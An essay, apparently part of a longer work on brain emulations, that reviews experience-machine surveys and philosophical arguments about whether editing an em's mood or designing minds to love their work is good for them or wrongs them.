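Nozick did not survey anyone about his 1974 experience machine, but *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students (84%) who were given his scenario preferred reality. Many of them gave reasons that the scenario had already ruled out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the set-up, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people.

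Philosophers seem to be no better than laypeople at answering the experience machine thought experiment as written. Among participants who chose reality in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (Löhr, 2018), 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored the terms of the story or added something to it. For example, one philosopher explained his choice by saying that his girlfriend would be sad.

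Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, suspected that people refuse because they don't want to give up the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. To test this, he reversed the story in a survey published in 2010. In his version, an official tells you that your whole life has taken place inside a machine. As the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) puts it, "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." You can either stay and forget the conversation or go back to your real life.

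De Brigard gave this story to American undergraduates, with 24 students for each version. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of those told nothing about their real life chose to leave the machine, as did 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only 13% (three students) of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison chose to leave.

De Brigard put this down to status quo bias, which Weijers defines as an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same. If people cared about reality as much as their refusal of Nozick's machine suggests, most would have chosen the real life in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard added that the life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

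The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13% with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. This exaggerates the bias, because the students behind the 13% figure had to choose between the machine and a prison. Comparing the 54% with Weijers's 84% is fairer, but even that 30-point gap is rough. The two groups came from different universities, and the 54% is based on only 24 students, so it could easily be off by 20 points.

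Basil Smith, another philosopher, objected in 2011 that a person who leaves De Brigard's machine also loses everyone she knows. He surveyed people of various ages and backgrounds in two countries, and 71% said they would stay in the machine if leaving meant starting life again from nothing. Wanting to keep one's friends is a good reason to stay and needn't be a bias. It is an odd reason for someone who cares about reality, though, because the friends in the machine may not exist.

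### A stranger called Boris

De Brigard's version has the opposite flaw to Nozick's. The machine is now the familiar option, so a bias towards the familiar favours pleasure instead of reality. Weijers tried to write a version that favoured neither, which Rowland (2017) reprints in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine always works. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine. (Rowland says there were 82, but 42 out of 77 is the only one of the two that gives Weijers's exact figure of 54.5%.)

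The wording changes several things at once. Readers judge a stranger's life instead of their own. The equal split makes neither option the status quo for Boris, and the assurance that the machine works addresses fears of a breakdown. In a 2011 trial, Weijers tested the split by itself. When it was included, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when it was left out. A modest effect of status quo bias would produce about this difference, which is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

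In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) divided the rise from Nozick's version to the Boris version into three steps. Removing distractions such as the fear of a breakdown added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and the equal split added 12. On these figures, status quo bias in the strict sense explains less than a third of the rise, though people may also favour the status quo less when they choose for somebody else.

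Rowland thought the Boris version was still unfair to reality because life in the machine was so much more enjoyable. Someone might think that reality is good for us and still advise Boris to give it up for enough pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this well, since far more students preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality.

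The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because the survey didn't let people give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. A better objection is that Boris would be just as happy in reality in this version, so even someone who was 95% sure of hedonism should choose reality in case hedonism is wrong.

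Together, the two Boris surveys suggest that most people care somewhat about living in reality, and that about half would give it up for a large enough gain in pleasure. Ems would face an easier choice, because they could get the pleasure from a mood edit without giving up reality.

### How much of reality is other people

Weijers also wanted to know whether people value reality itself or the company of the people in it. He asked 140 Americans online to imagine that it was 2062 and that they could have a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet improved versions of their favourite people but nobody real. Of these, 42% thought they should accept. For another 101 people, he added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept.

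A mood edit that didn't affect friendships might therefore meet much less resistance than the tank does. The result also suggests that resistance among ems could collapse, because an em would have less reason to refuse an edit if its clan-mates had all taken it and it had made them less interested in the em's company.

In the first of these surveys, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter the machine. This makes sense if they had less to lose. But Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, and depression didn't clearly predict answers in the second survey.

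### Pills in place of machines

In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a pill as a more ordinary alternative to the tank. Of the people they asked, 29% accepted a short version of the machine, 53% accepted a pill that produced pleasant experiences, and 89% accepted a pill that improved their overall functioning.

The experience pill is the closest thing in these surveys to a mood edit. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it changes how the world feels but not what a person perceives. It therefore tests whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances, rather than whether they want contact with reality. Nearly half of the respondents still refused it. Some may have shared Nozick's concern that happiness should be fitting, and others may have worried about addiction, which an em could perhaps avoid.

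The step from machine to pill also changes both how familiar the method is and whether the user stays in touch with reality. People are used to swallowing pills and not to floating in tanks, so familiarity may explain part of the rise from 29% to 53%. A study could separate the two effects by offering a pill that puts its user into a convincing dream, or a tank that people visit for an hour to come out more cheerful.

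The functioning pill changes what people can do as well as how they feel, so someone who takes it and then enjoys her work has presumably earned some of the enjoyment. The 89% is therefore encouraging for edits that make an em both happier and better at its job, but those edits pay for themselves and least need public support. It is weak evidence about edits that raise mood without changing performance.

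Pleasure alone is much less popular. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked people about a future in which everyone is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this would be a good future. This scenario is closer to wireheading than to enjoying one's work, and the result suggests that most people share Alexander's distaste for wireheading.

### Traits that people want to keep

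Many people have taken a drug that affects how they think or feel. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they are. For example, they were less willing to change how comfortable they felt with other people than how well they could concentrate.

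An em's mood set point is probably more like social comfort than concentration, since people often describe a friend as cheerful or gloomy when asked what she is like. If so, people would resist a lasting mood change more than they would resist Alexander's simulated stimulant. Employers would then find it easiest to get agreement to the stimulant, the edit that does least for the worker's happiness.

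This reluctance is not very firm, however. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertising slogans that presented a drug as helping them be who they already were, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose, and people no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a changed mood can be a person's own, but a slogan was enough to change how these people felt about it. A firm recruiting volunteers for scanning would presumably use slogans to reduce their reluctance too.

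### What attitudes can prove

A survey can show what people value, but most people may be mistaken about what is good for them. Critics of hedonism therefore need a further step, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as an inference to the best explanation. If many people value reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that it really is valuable. This inference became less convincing after a new version of the story raised acceptance from 16% to 55%, showing that fear of the unfamiliar explains at least some of the refusals.

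De Brigard still thinks so in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which adds aversion to risk as another possible cause and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning in what they do there. But people in Second Life meet other real people, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about life alone in a tank. It is better evidence that ems could care about their lives in virtual offices.

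Smith doubts that surveys can settle the matter. He argued in 2011 that people filling in a form can't adopt the state of mind of somebody who really faces such a choice. In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, he allows that surveys can test some thought experiments, but only those that people can understand without much feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may judge more rationally when they are calm. Perhaps they do, but a calm student also finds it hard to imagine a twelve-hour day at subsistence, and the value of a mood edit depends on what that day is like.

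None of these respondents faced a poor em's choice between an edit and unrelieved toil. Nozick deliberately excluded that sort of choice, writing in 1989 that the question was not whether the machine is better than "extremely dire alternatives" such as a life of torture. De Brigard's prison version comes closest, and 21 of the 24 students preferred a comfortable illusion. An em that accepted an edit would give up less than they did, because its work and friends would remain real. But it would have to agree to a change, whereas the students could keep the illusion by staying as they were.

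Status quo bias would also make it hard to learn much by asking ems which mood they prefer. Suppose a clan edits one of its members and makes all later copies from the edited version. Each copy wakes up with the raised mood as its normal state, and may refuse an offer to restore the old mood simply because it is used to the new one. An unedited copy of the same person may refuse the edit for the same reason. The clan could do better by treating an em like Boris, letting it spend alternate weeks in each mood, with clear memories of both, and then asking which it wants to keep. Its current mood might still affect its answer, so the clan should ask once in each mood.

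Majority opinion also poorly predicts what would happen in a competitive market, where firms need only copy people who accept the edits. Even Nozick's tank attracted 16% of Weijers's students, far more than the 1% that Alexander thought would be enough. An edit that reduced output would lose out however many people wanted it.

Opinion could have more influence through the law. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Voters might forbid edits many of them would secretly like, or permit edits they would never accept for themselves. Surveys meant to predict how a government would treat mood edits should ask people what they would allow, but most of these surveys asked only what they would choose.

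## Whether an edited life is good, and whose life it is

Philosophers disagree about whether an edited life is good, no matter how many people would choose it. For example, an em might draft contracts for twelve hours a day at a subsistence wage. It finds the work tedious and would rather be reading history. On Monday night a technician edits it, and on Tuesday it loves drafting. Its hours, pay and quality of work stay the same. It remembers Monday clearly and still likes history, but no longer minds having so little time for it.

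The drafter may have asked for this edit, its employer may have ordered it without asking the drafter, or the technician may have made it before the em first woke up. Theories differ on whether to treat these cases alike.

### Three theories and one drafter

Hedonists count the edit as a gain if it makes the drafter enjoy its work. If an hour of drafting used to feel like −1 and now feels like 2, each twelve-hour day is better by 36. If the technician only strengthened the drafter's urge to draft, an hour might still feel like −1. It doesn't matter to hedonists who ordered the edit, unless that later affects how somebody feels. Fred Feldman, a philosopher who defends hedonism, has also proposed a version in which pleasure counts for more when its object deserves it. In that version, the size of the gain would depend on how much contracts deserve to be enjoyed.

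Desire theorists have more trouble. On Monday the drafter wanted to be doing something else, and on Tuesday it wants exactly what it has. If each satisfied desire improves a life, the edit is a great success. Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that premise in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose someone gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you wake with an intense desire for an injection, and you always have plenty of the drug. You satisfy one of your strongest desires every day, but hardly anyone would think your life had improved.

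Parfit's alternative is to ask which whole life the person prefers. A drafter that asked for the edit preferred, both before and after it, the life in which it loves drafting. If an employer imposed the edit, the drafter's preference changed with it, and the theory needs a further rule to determine which preference counts. A desire theorist also can't assume that the drafter would have agreed to the edit because it would feel better. Econlib describes a survey that asked people whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990. More people chose 1990 while expecting to be happier in 1950 than chose 1950 while expecting to be happier in 1990.

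The edit looks good to an objective-list theorist too, because the drafter has gained pleasure and kept its knowledge, friends and achievements. The exception is if the em's old dislike of the work would have driven it to find something better. Parfit also suggested that pleasure and worthwhile activity may be valuable mainly in combination, which would make the value of the edit depend on the value of drafting. Drafting a contract that keeps two firms out of court has some value, but perhaps not enough to justify spending twelve hours a day on such work.

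### Feelings that fit

Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, distinguishes hedonic reasons, which are reasons to make ourselves feel better, from affective reasons, which are reasons to feel a certain way because of what has happened. We should take a painkiller for a headache because only hedonic reasons apply. A death also gives us an affective reason to grieve, which conflicts with the hedonic reason to feel better. Kahane thinks we put the affective reason first, since few of us would think it right to prevent grief for someone we loved by taking a nice holiday, even if that worked. He allows that this may change when the suffering becomes bad enough.

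Kahane's example closest to the drafter's case is a man who has been doing very badly, perhaps because he has lost his job. Kahane says the man has good reason to take a pill that cheers him up if he is more miserable than his situation warrants, but that taking it seems wrong if his misery is about right. He thinks even a diagnosis of depression is first of all a judgement that someone's feelings are out of proportion to their circumstances.

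Anyone who raises this objection to the drafter's edit has to say what the drafter should feel, and about what. Most people find contracts dull, but a lawyer who enjoys them isn't making a mistake. Resentment seems a more appropriate response to working twelve hours a day for bare running costs. A precise edit could make the drafter enjoy contracts without changing its feelings about its pay, so it would still think it had a terrible deal. An employer probably wouldn't order that edit, but an em choosing for itself might.

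Kahane also considers the worry that a feeling can be right but have the wrong cause. If a pill made you believe something true, you would have the right belief but no evidence for it. Similarly, someone whose life is going well but who feels happy because of a pill isn't responding to how well it is going. Kahane replies that the second-best option can be better than nothing. For example, people whose upbringing makes them unable to believe in evolution, however strong the evidence, might still be better off with a pill that made them believe it. He also replies that a better mood may help people notice good things that were there all along.

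A clan could test whether that had happened to the drafter by giving it a neat contract and a botched one. If the botched contract annoys it, its pleasure depends at least partly on the quality of the work. If it is thrilled with both, the edit produces pleasure regardless of quality. In Greg Egan's 1997 story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", a twelve-year-old boy has this second kind of happiness. A brain tumour raises his level of a natural opioid, and he stays happy even after he learns how dangerous the tumour is.

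Kahane is fairly favourable to mood enhancers. He thinks good things have a stronger claim on our feelings than bad ones. The world contains so much misery that anyone who felt all of it in proportion would never be cheerful, yet most of us think people should look on the bright side. This gives some support for a drafter that thinks more about its friends than about its wages, but none for an em that feels cheerful whatever happens. As he points out, we don't admire even a saint who smiles brightly while loved ones are dying.

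Kahane adds that our feelings were never very responsive to reasons, citing evidence that people's happiness tends to return to a set point. He overstates how fully it returns, but he is right about temperament. If two ems do the same dull work and only one hates it, because of its original's genes, it is hard to see why that em should keep its dislike.

The critic Louis Menand raised a puzzle about timing in *The New Yorker*, and a reader put it to Greenberg (2010), a philosopher at the website AskPhilosophers. Suppose a pill could take away the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite that come with bereavement, but leave your love and your memories as they are. Should you take it, if you would only feel today as you were going to feel in six months anyway? The drafter could face a similar choice. Its clan might run an unedited copy for a year and find that it comes to like drafting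 without any edit, so editing the drafter now would only bring those feelings forward. This seems much less troubling than skipping grief, because the drafter doesn't owe anyone a year of boredom. It would be more troubling if the copy came to like drafting only because it had become good at it, since the edited em would have the pleasure without the skill.

An unfitting feeling may also be a mistake without being bad for the person who has it. Kahane leaves open whether fitting feelings make a life go better. If they don't, a drafter that loves a bad job is wrong about the job but may still have a good life. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, suggests in passing that making a mind happy about its own servitude might be a further harm, because happiness is the wrong response to a loss of autonomy. A hedonist would reject this suggestion.

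If we take affective reasons seriously, people can have good reason to make themselves feel worse. Kahane accepts this odd consequence and gives the example of someone who, after years of therapy, manages to grieve for a childhood loss. A drafter might sensibly buy an edit to make itself angrier after discovering that its employer had cheated it.

### Finding a self or making one

Kahane thinks his worry explains part of what people mean when they call a drugged mood inauthentic. He prefers to avoid the word because people disagree about what it means. But people who use it are often asking whether a feeling is really one's own, which is a question he doesn't address.

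Philosophers began to argue about this in the 1990s, after the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient, Tess, in *Listening to Prozac*. Tess did very well on the drug, and when she stopped taking it she told him she wasn't herself. The bioethicist Carl Elliott was suspicious of such stories. He imagined an accountant in the suburbs of Illinois who looks at his house and lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. Elliott doubts that a psychiatrist should treat the feeling with Prozac, because the accountant may be right about his life. Elliott would also worry if a drug gave Elliott himself a better personality, because it wouldn't be his own.

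David DeGrazia replied in "Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation" (2000), which describes a woman called Marina who is not ill but wants Prozac to make her more outgoing and decisive. DeGrazia doesn't think she has a fixed self that the drug would cover up. He thinks people make themselves what they are, partly by choosing jobs, friends and sometimes therapy, and that the result is authentic if they do it autonomously and honestly. Erik Parens pointed out in 2005 that both sides in this dispute care about authenticity. One side starts from gratitude for what people have been given, and the other from a wish to create themselves. Parens thinks most of us are drawn to both.

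If the drafter asked for its edit, DeGrazia can say that its love of drafting is its own. Elliott's view is harder to apply, because the drafter's old dislike of contracts might have come from the original's deepest values or from one bad supervisor. Copying makes the idea of a true self harder still to apply. Suppose two copies of one person think carefully about the edit, and one takes it while the other decides to go on hating contracts. Both may be authentic if people create themselves, but if each person has one true self to discover, at least one copy is mistaken about what that self is.

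Some edits also change much more of a mind than others. In his 2009 essay "Changing Emotions", Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man who becomes a woman in mind as well as body, and asks what she would make of his memories of being attracted to women. The brain circuits that gave those memories their feeling would have changed, so unless an engineer rewrote the memories too, much of her past would seem alien to her. The drafter's memories of Monday raise the same problem on a small scale. Plenty of people remember hating olives and enjoy them now. But if the em had spent years planning its escape from the office, and had made most of its friends by complaining about work, the edit would make much of its past hard to understand.

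The later part of Egan's story raises a problem for self-creation. Treatment kills the boy's tumour but also destroys his ability to feel pleasure. Many years later he gets a neural prosthesis based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys everything that any of them enjoyed. He then learns to adjust his preferences, but has hardly any of his own to guide him. The drafter is better off, because on Monday it already has values and can ask whether loving its job would suit them. But after a hundred edits, each approved by the version before, it could have a character that the first version would have hated. This is a reason to let an early copy review the whole series, much as Bostrom's safety pacts would.

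### When the employer makes the edit

An em whose employer edited it without asking could end up identical to an em that asked for the same edit. Hedonists have to say that the two lives are then equally good. Bales retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows why many people still see an important difference. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less and is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and makes her just like Ann. It is natural to think that Ann runs her own life and Beth no longer does, though their minds are now much the same. If so, autonomy depends partly on how someone came to have her desires.

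The method used to change a mind matters as well. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, imagines a professor who wants a talented student to become a philosopher and develop his theory. In one version he gives her slanted advice, leaving out the philosophy graduates he knows who have good careers in business, law or journalism. In another he slips a mind-control pill into her water. She ends up equally determined to become a philosopher in both, but the pill seems much worse because it overrides abilities and values that she developed without him. Chomanski thinks that even secretly giving her a pill that improved her critical thinking, and then persuading her by argument, would be worse than slanted advice.

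An employer who secretly edits a working em is doing much the same as the professor with the mind-control pill. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to this sort of treatment. A Kantian can say that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. Someone who cares only about welfare can say that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with the choices of outsiders who know less. The welfare objection may be weaker for ems, because an employer who has tried the edit on fifty copies could know better than the drafter how the drafter will feel about it. The Kantian objection doesn't depend on what the employer knows.

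An intermediate case is the employer who asks for consent but adds that an em that refuses will lose the job to a copy that agrees. A drafter at subsistence has no savings, so if it lost its job it would soon lose its hardware. Its consent would therefore be little evidence that it approved of the edit. Accepting might still be its best option, since the choice is between an enjoyable job and no life at all, but then the objection is to the em's options more than to the edit.

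### Contentment with too little

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences. People often come to think less of something they can't have, without noticing the change. Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. A drafter that orders its own edit is planning its character. It knows what it is doing and doesn't have to believe anything false about the pleasures of history. If an employer imposes the edit, the employer is planning the drafter's character.

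One sign of sour grapes is that the old preference returns when the option becomes available. So the clan could offer the edited drafter a job as a historian, with the same hours and pay, and let it try the work for a week. If it went back to drafting, it would not be praising its job merely for lack of an alternative. But a strong enough edit would also make it go back, so its choice couldn't show that the job was good for it.

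The economist Amartya Sen argued that contentment is a poor measure of deprived people's well-being, because people with little hope learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said the same, although widows in India tended to be especially deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks for years at a kiln in southern India. Only the men there could move up to better-paid work, and Jayamma seems to have regarded this as just the way things were.

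These cases are less like the drafter's than they seem. The widows were probably wrong about their health, which a doctor could have checked, whereas the drafter isn't wrong about enjoying its work. To show that Jayamma's life lacked something, Nussbaum must also claim that fair pay and a chance of promotion are good for people whether or not they miss them. If that is true, the drafter's life lacks something too, but it lacked the same things on Monday, when the drafter was also miserable. The edit didn't cause the deprivation, although it may prolong it, because contented workers are less likely to demand better terms.

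L. W. Sumner, in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, comes closer to saying the contentment itself may not count. He thinks a person's life goes well when they are happy with it, provided their happiness is informed and autonomous. To be informed, the drafter has to know about anything that would change how it feels about its life. Someone could tell it about the edit, its employer's profits and the jobs it might have had, and see whether it stayed content. The autonomy requirement is harder to meet, because Sumner distrusts satisfaction produced by indoctrination or programming, and an edit that an employer imposes is literally programming.

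Suppose, though, that drafting gave the em constant headaches, and its employer edited them away without asking. The employer would have had no right to do this, but the em would still be better off. If relief can benefit someone who never agreed to it, it isn't clear why enjoyment can't. Sumner's requirements seem more useful for deciding when to trust what people say about their lives than for deciding which of their feelings count toward their well-being.

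So adaptive preferences mainly show that the drafter's approval is poor evidence that its life is good. An employer can't defend an edit by pointing out that the edited ems seem happy. That doesn't mean their lives are bad. Someone who thinks autonomy is part of a good life can also say that an imposed edit makes the drafter's life worse in one respect. That life could still be better overall, especially if the drafter was wretched before the edit.

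### People designed to love the work

The objection about overriding an em's wishes seems to disappear if the em never had any other wishes. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends creating such workers. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person out of flesh or metal with any inborn likes and dislikes. One button makes somebody who loves washing and folding laundry as much as most of us love a good meal.

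Petersen works up to this button in stages. The machine could first make an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. It could then make someone with no taste for tobacco and an unusual love of mathematics. Natural selection might produce such people in the distant future, and nobody would say they were less free than we are. If the machine made an exact duplicate of one of them, it would be strange if the duplicate were less free only because somebody had designed it. Petersen then makes the same argument for a person who loves helping others, and finally for the one who loves laundry.

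Mark Walker, another philosopher, had already objected to a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children. He calls it a "happy slave", because its makers have robbed it of the chance to choose its own plan of life. Petersen answers that someone born with a passion for laundry is as free as someone born with an equal passion for sculpture. Both could reconsider, as Gandhi did when he reasoned himself out of eating. Petersen adds that if the laundry lover changed its mind, it would be wrong to make it carry on, and that if the world ran out of laundry, we would have a duty to dirty clothes for it to wash.

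A life of doing laundry may still sound unfulfilling. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were higher than others, and that people who had tried both kinds could tell which. Petersen replies that someone designed to enjoy laundry might try both Shakespeare and laundry and prefer laundry. They could also enjoy both, as people enjoy both food and books. He adds that, in the big picture, our own ambitions don't look any more meaningful than doing laundry.

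Petersen also asks who the victim would be. Nobody existed to be harmed before the machine made the laundry lover, and pressing the sculptor's button would have made someone else. He concedes that making the sculptor might be better if you could make only one of them, but sees nothing wrong with making both. If it were wrong to add worthwhile lives that fell short of the best, we would have to stop animals from breeding, and people might have to stop having children once the machine could make someone capable of higher pleasures.

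### Servants with no other wishes

Bales thinks willing servants would lack autonomy even if they were happy and free to leave. These servants are artificial minds as sophisticated as ours that want only to serve. Such a servant vacuums because somebody wants a clean room and cooks because somebody wants dinner, so all its desires derive from other people's. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, and Bales thinks a servant with no independent wishes at all would lack it even more. A designer who makes such a person treats them as a tool.

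Labradors might seem to be a counterexample, since people bred them to enjoy fetching and hardly anyone minds. Bales replies that Labradors have plenty of desires unrelated to us, and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough. He also thinks that respecting a dog's agency requires much less than respecting a person's.

The drafter is more like the Labrador in this respect than like Bales's servant. It is a copy of a human being and still cares about its friends and about history. It also loves contracts for their own sake, not whatever its employer wants. Bales would still object if someone had designed it to suit an employer, because he thinks it matters why a mind was created as well as what it wants. But he allows that a mind can be created to serve people to some extent without impairing its autonomy, if it has enough other desires of the right kind. His objection applies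 much more strongly to the workers in Alexander's forecast, who think only about their task.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object more specifically to servants so devoted that they would die to satisfy a trivial human wish. They argue that such a servant fails to see that it matters as much as the people it serves. A spur that cheerfully ends at six o'clock so that a firm can save on hardware looks uncomfortably similar. The spur might answer that it is losing only an afternoon's memories, because other copies of it will carry on. But that answer depends on the spur's view of survival, which an employer could also have edited.

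Bales worries that he may be wrong to apply human standards to minds that aren't human, since autonomy might matter to us only because of something peculiar to human psychology. This worry applies less to ems, because they have human psychology. If people need some independence to live well, ems copied from them probably do too, unless the edit has removed the need.

### Editing before the first morning

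Chomanski says the mind-control pill is a poor comparison for designing a new person, because a new person has no values to override. A better comparison is a professor who meets a student with no career plans at the start of her first year and gradually instils in her a love of philosophy. This is still manipulative, but it fills a gap that something else would otherwise have filled.

That may be true of a person from the Person-o-Matic, but an em starts as a copy of somebody who already has a character. If the technician edits a stored scan before anyone runs it, the em never spends a waking moment disliking its job. But it has the memories and values of a person who disliked drafting and never agreed to love it, so the edit is more like giving the pill to a student in her sleep.

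Petersen's argument that nobody is worse off also becomes doubtful, because it relies on the claim that a different button would have made a different person. The stored scan could have woken up without the edit, and most people would say that the same person had woken up in a different mood. If so, we can ask whether the edit made that person better or worse off, just as we can for an em that has been working for years.

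A clan can avoid the problem by editing a volunteer and then copying it. Each copy wakes up loving its work and remembers asking for the edit. The edit may still be regrettable, for instance if the volunteer agreed only out of desperation. But the copies never refused it, so this is the clearest case of creating an em that is already edited.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

A designer can act badly even if the person designed has a good life. Chomanski has argued elsewhere that designers of willing servants are manipulative, which is a fault in them whether or not their servants suffer. Bales gives the everyday example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. She may be no worse off, but he shouldn't have made her choice for her.

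He also uses a case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Although the child's life may be better than no life, Bales thinks, as Kavka did, that the couple have done something terrible. He explains this with Doran Smolkin's proposal that we wrong people if we create them without some of the main things they need to flourish. Bales thinks autonomy is one of those things.

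Kavka's case is less persuasive when applied to a contented drafter. An enslaved child will probably want to leave and its owner will stop it, while the drafter may be free to leave but not want to. The two cases are much closer if the employer has also removed the drafter's ability to want anything else. Neither philosopher is certain. Petersen admits he sometimes feels something is "ethically fishy" about his own conclusion, though he suspects the feeling may be like the fear of walking on a transparent bridge we know is safe.

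The law could treat these cases differently. Chomanski thinks it may well be immoral to build servile people, but that the state generally should not punish it, except perhaps when the servility is extreme. He imagines someone locking the professor in a cupboard, which seems wildly excessive as a response to slanted advice but more reasonable as a response to using the mind-control pill. On this reasoning, a government could punish employers who edit existing ems without consent and leave clans free to copy willing volunteers. It would have to decide whether a stored scan counts as an existing em, a decision in which employers would have a strong interest.

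A court would also have to decide how to help a drafter whose employer had edited it illegally. The edited drafter loves its work and may beg to stay that way, so reversing the edit by force would override its wishes a second time. If somebody had saved a copy before the edit, the court could start that copy, let it decide whether to be edited, and make the employer pay to run both.
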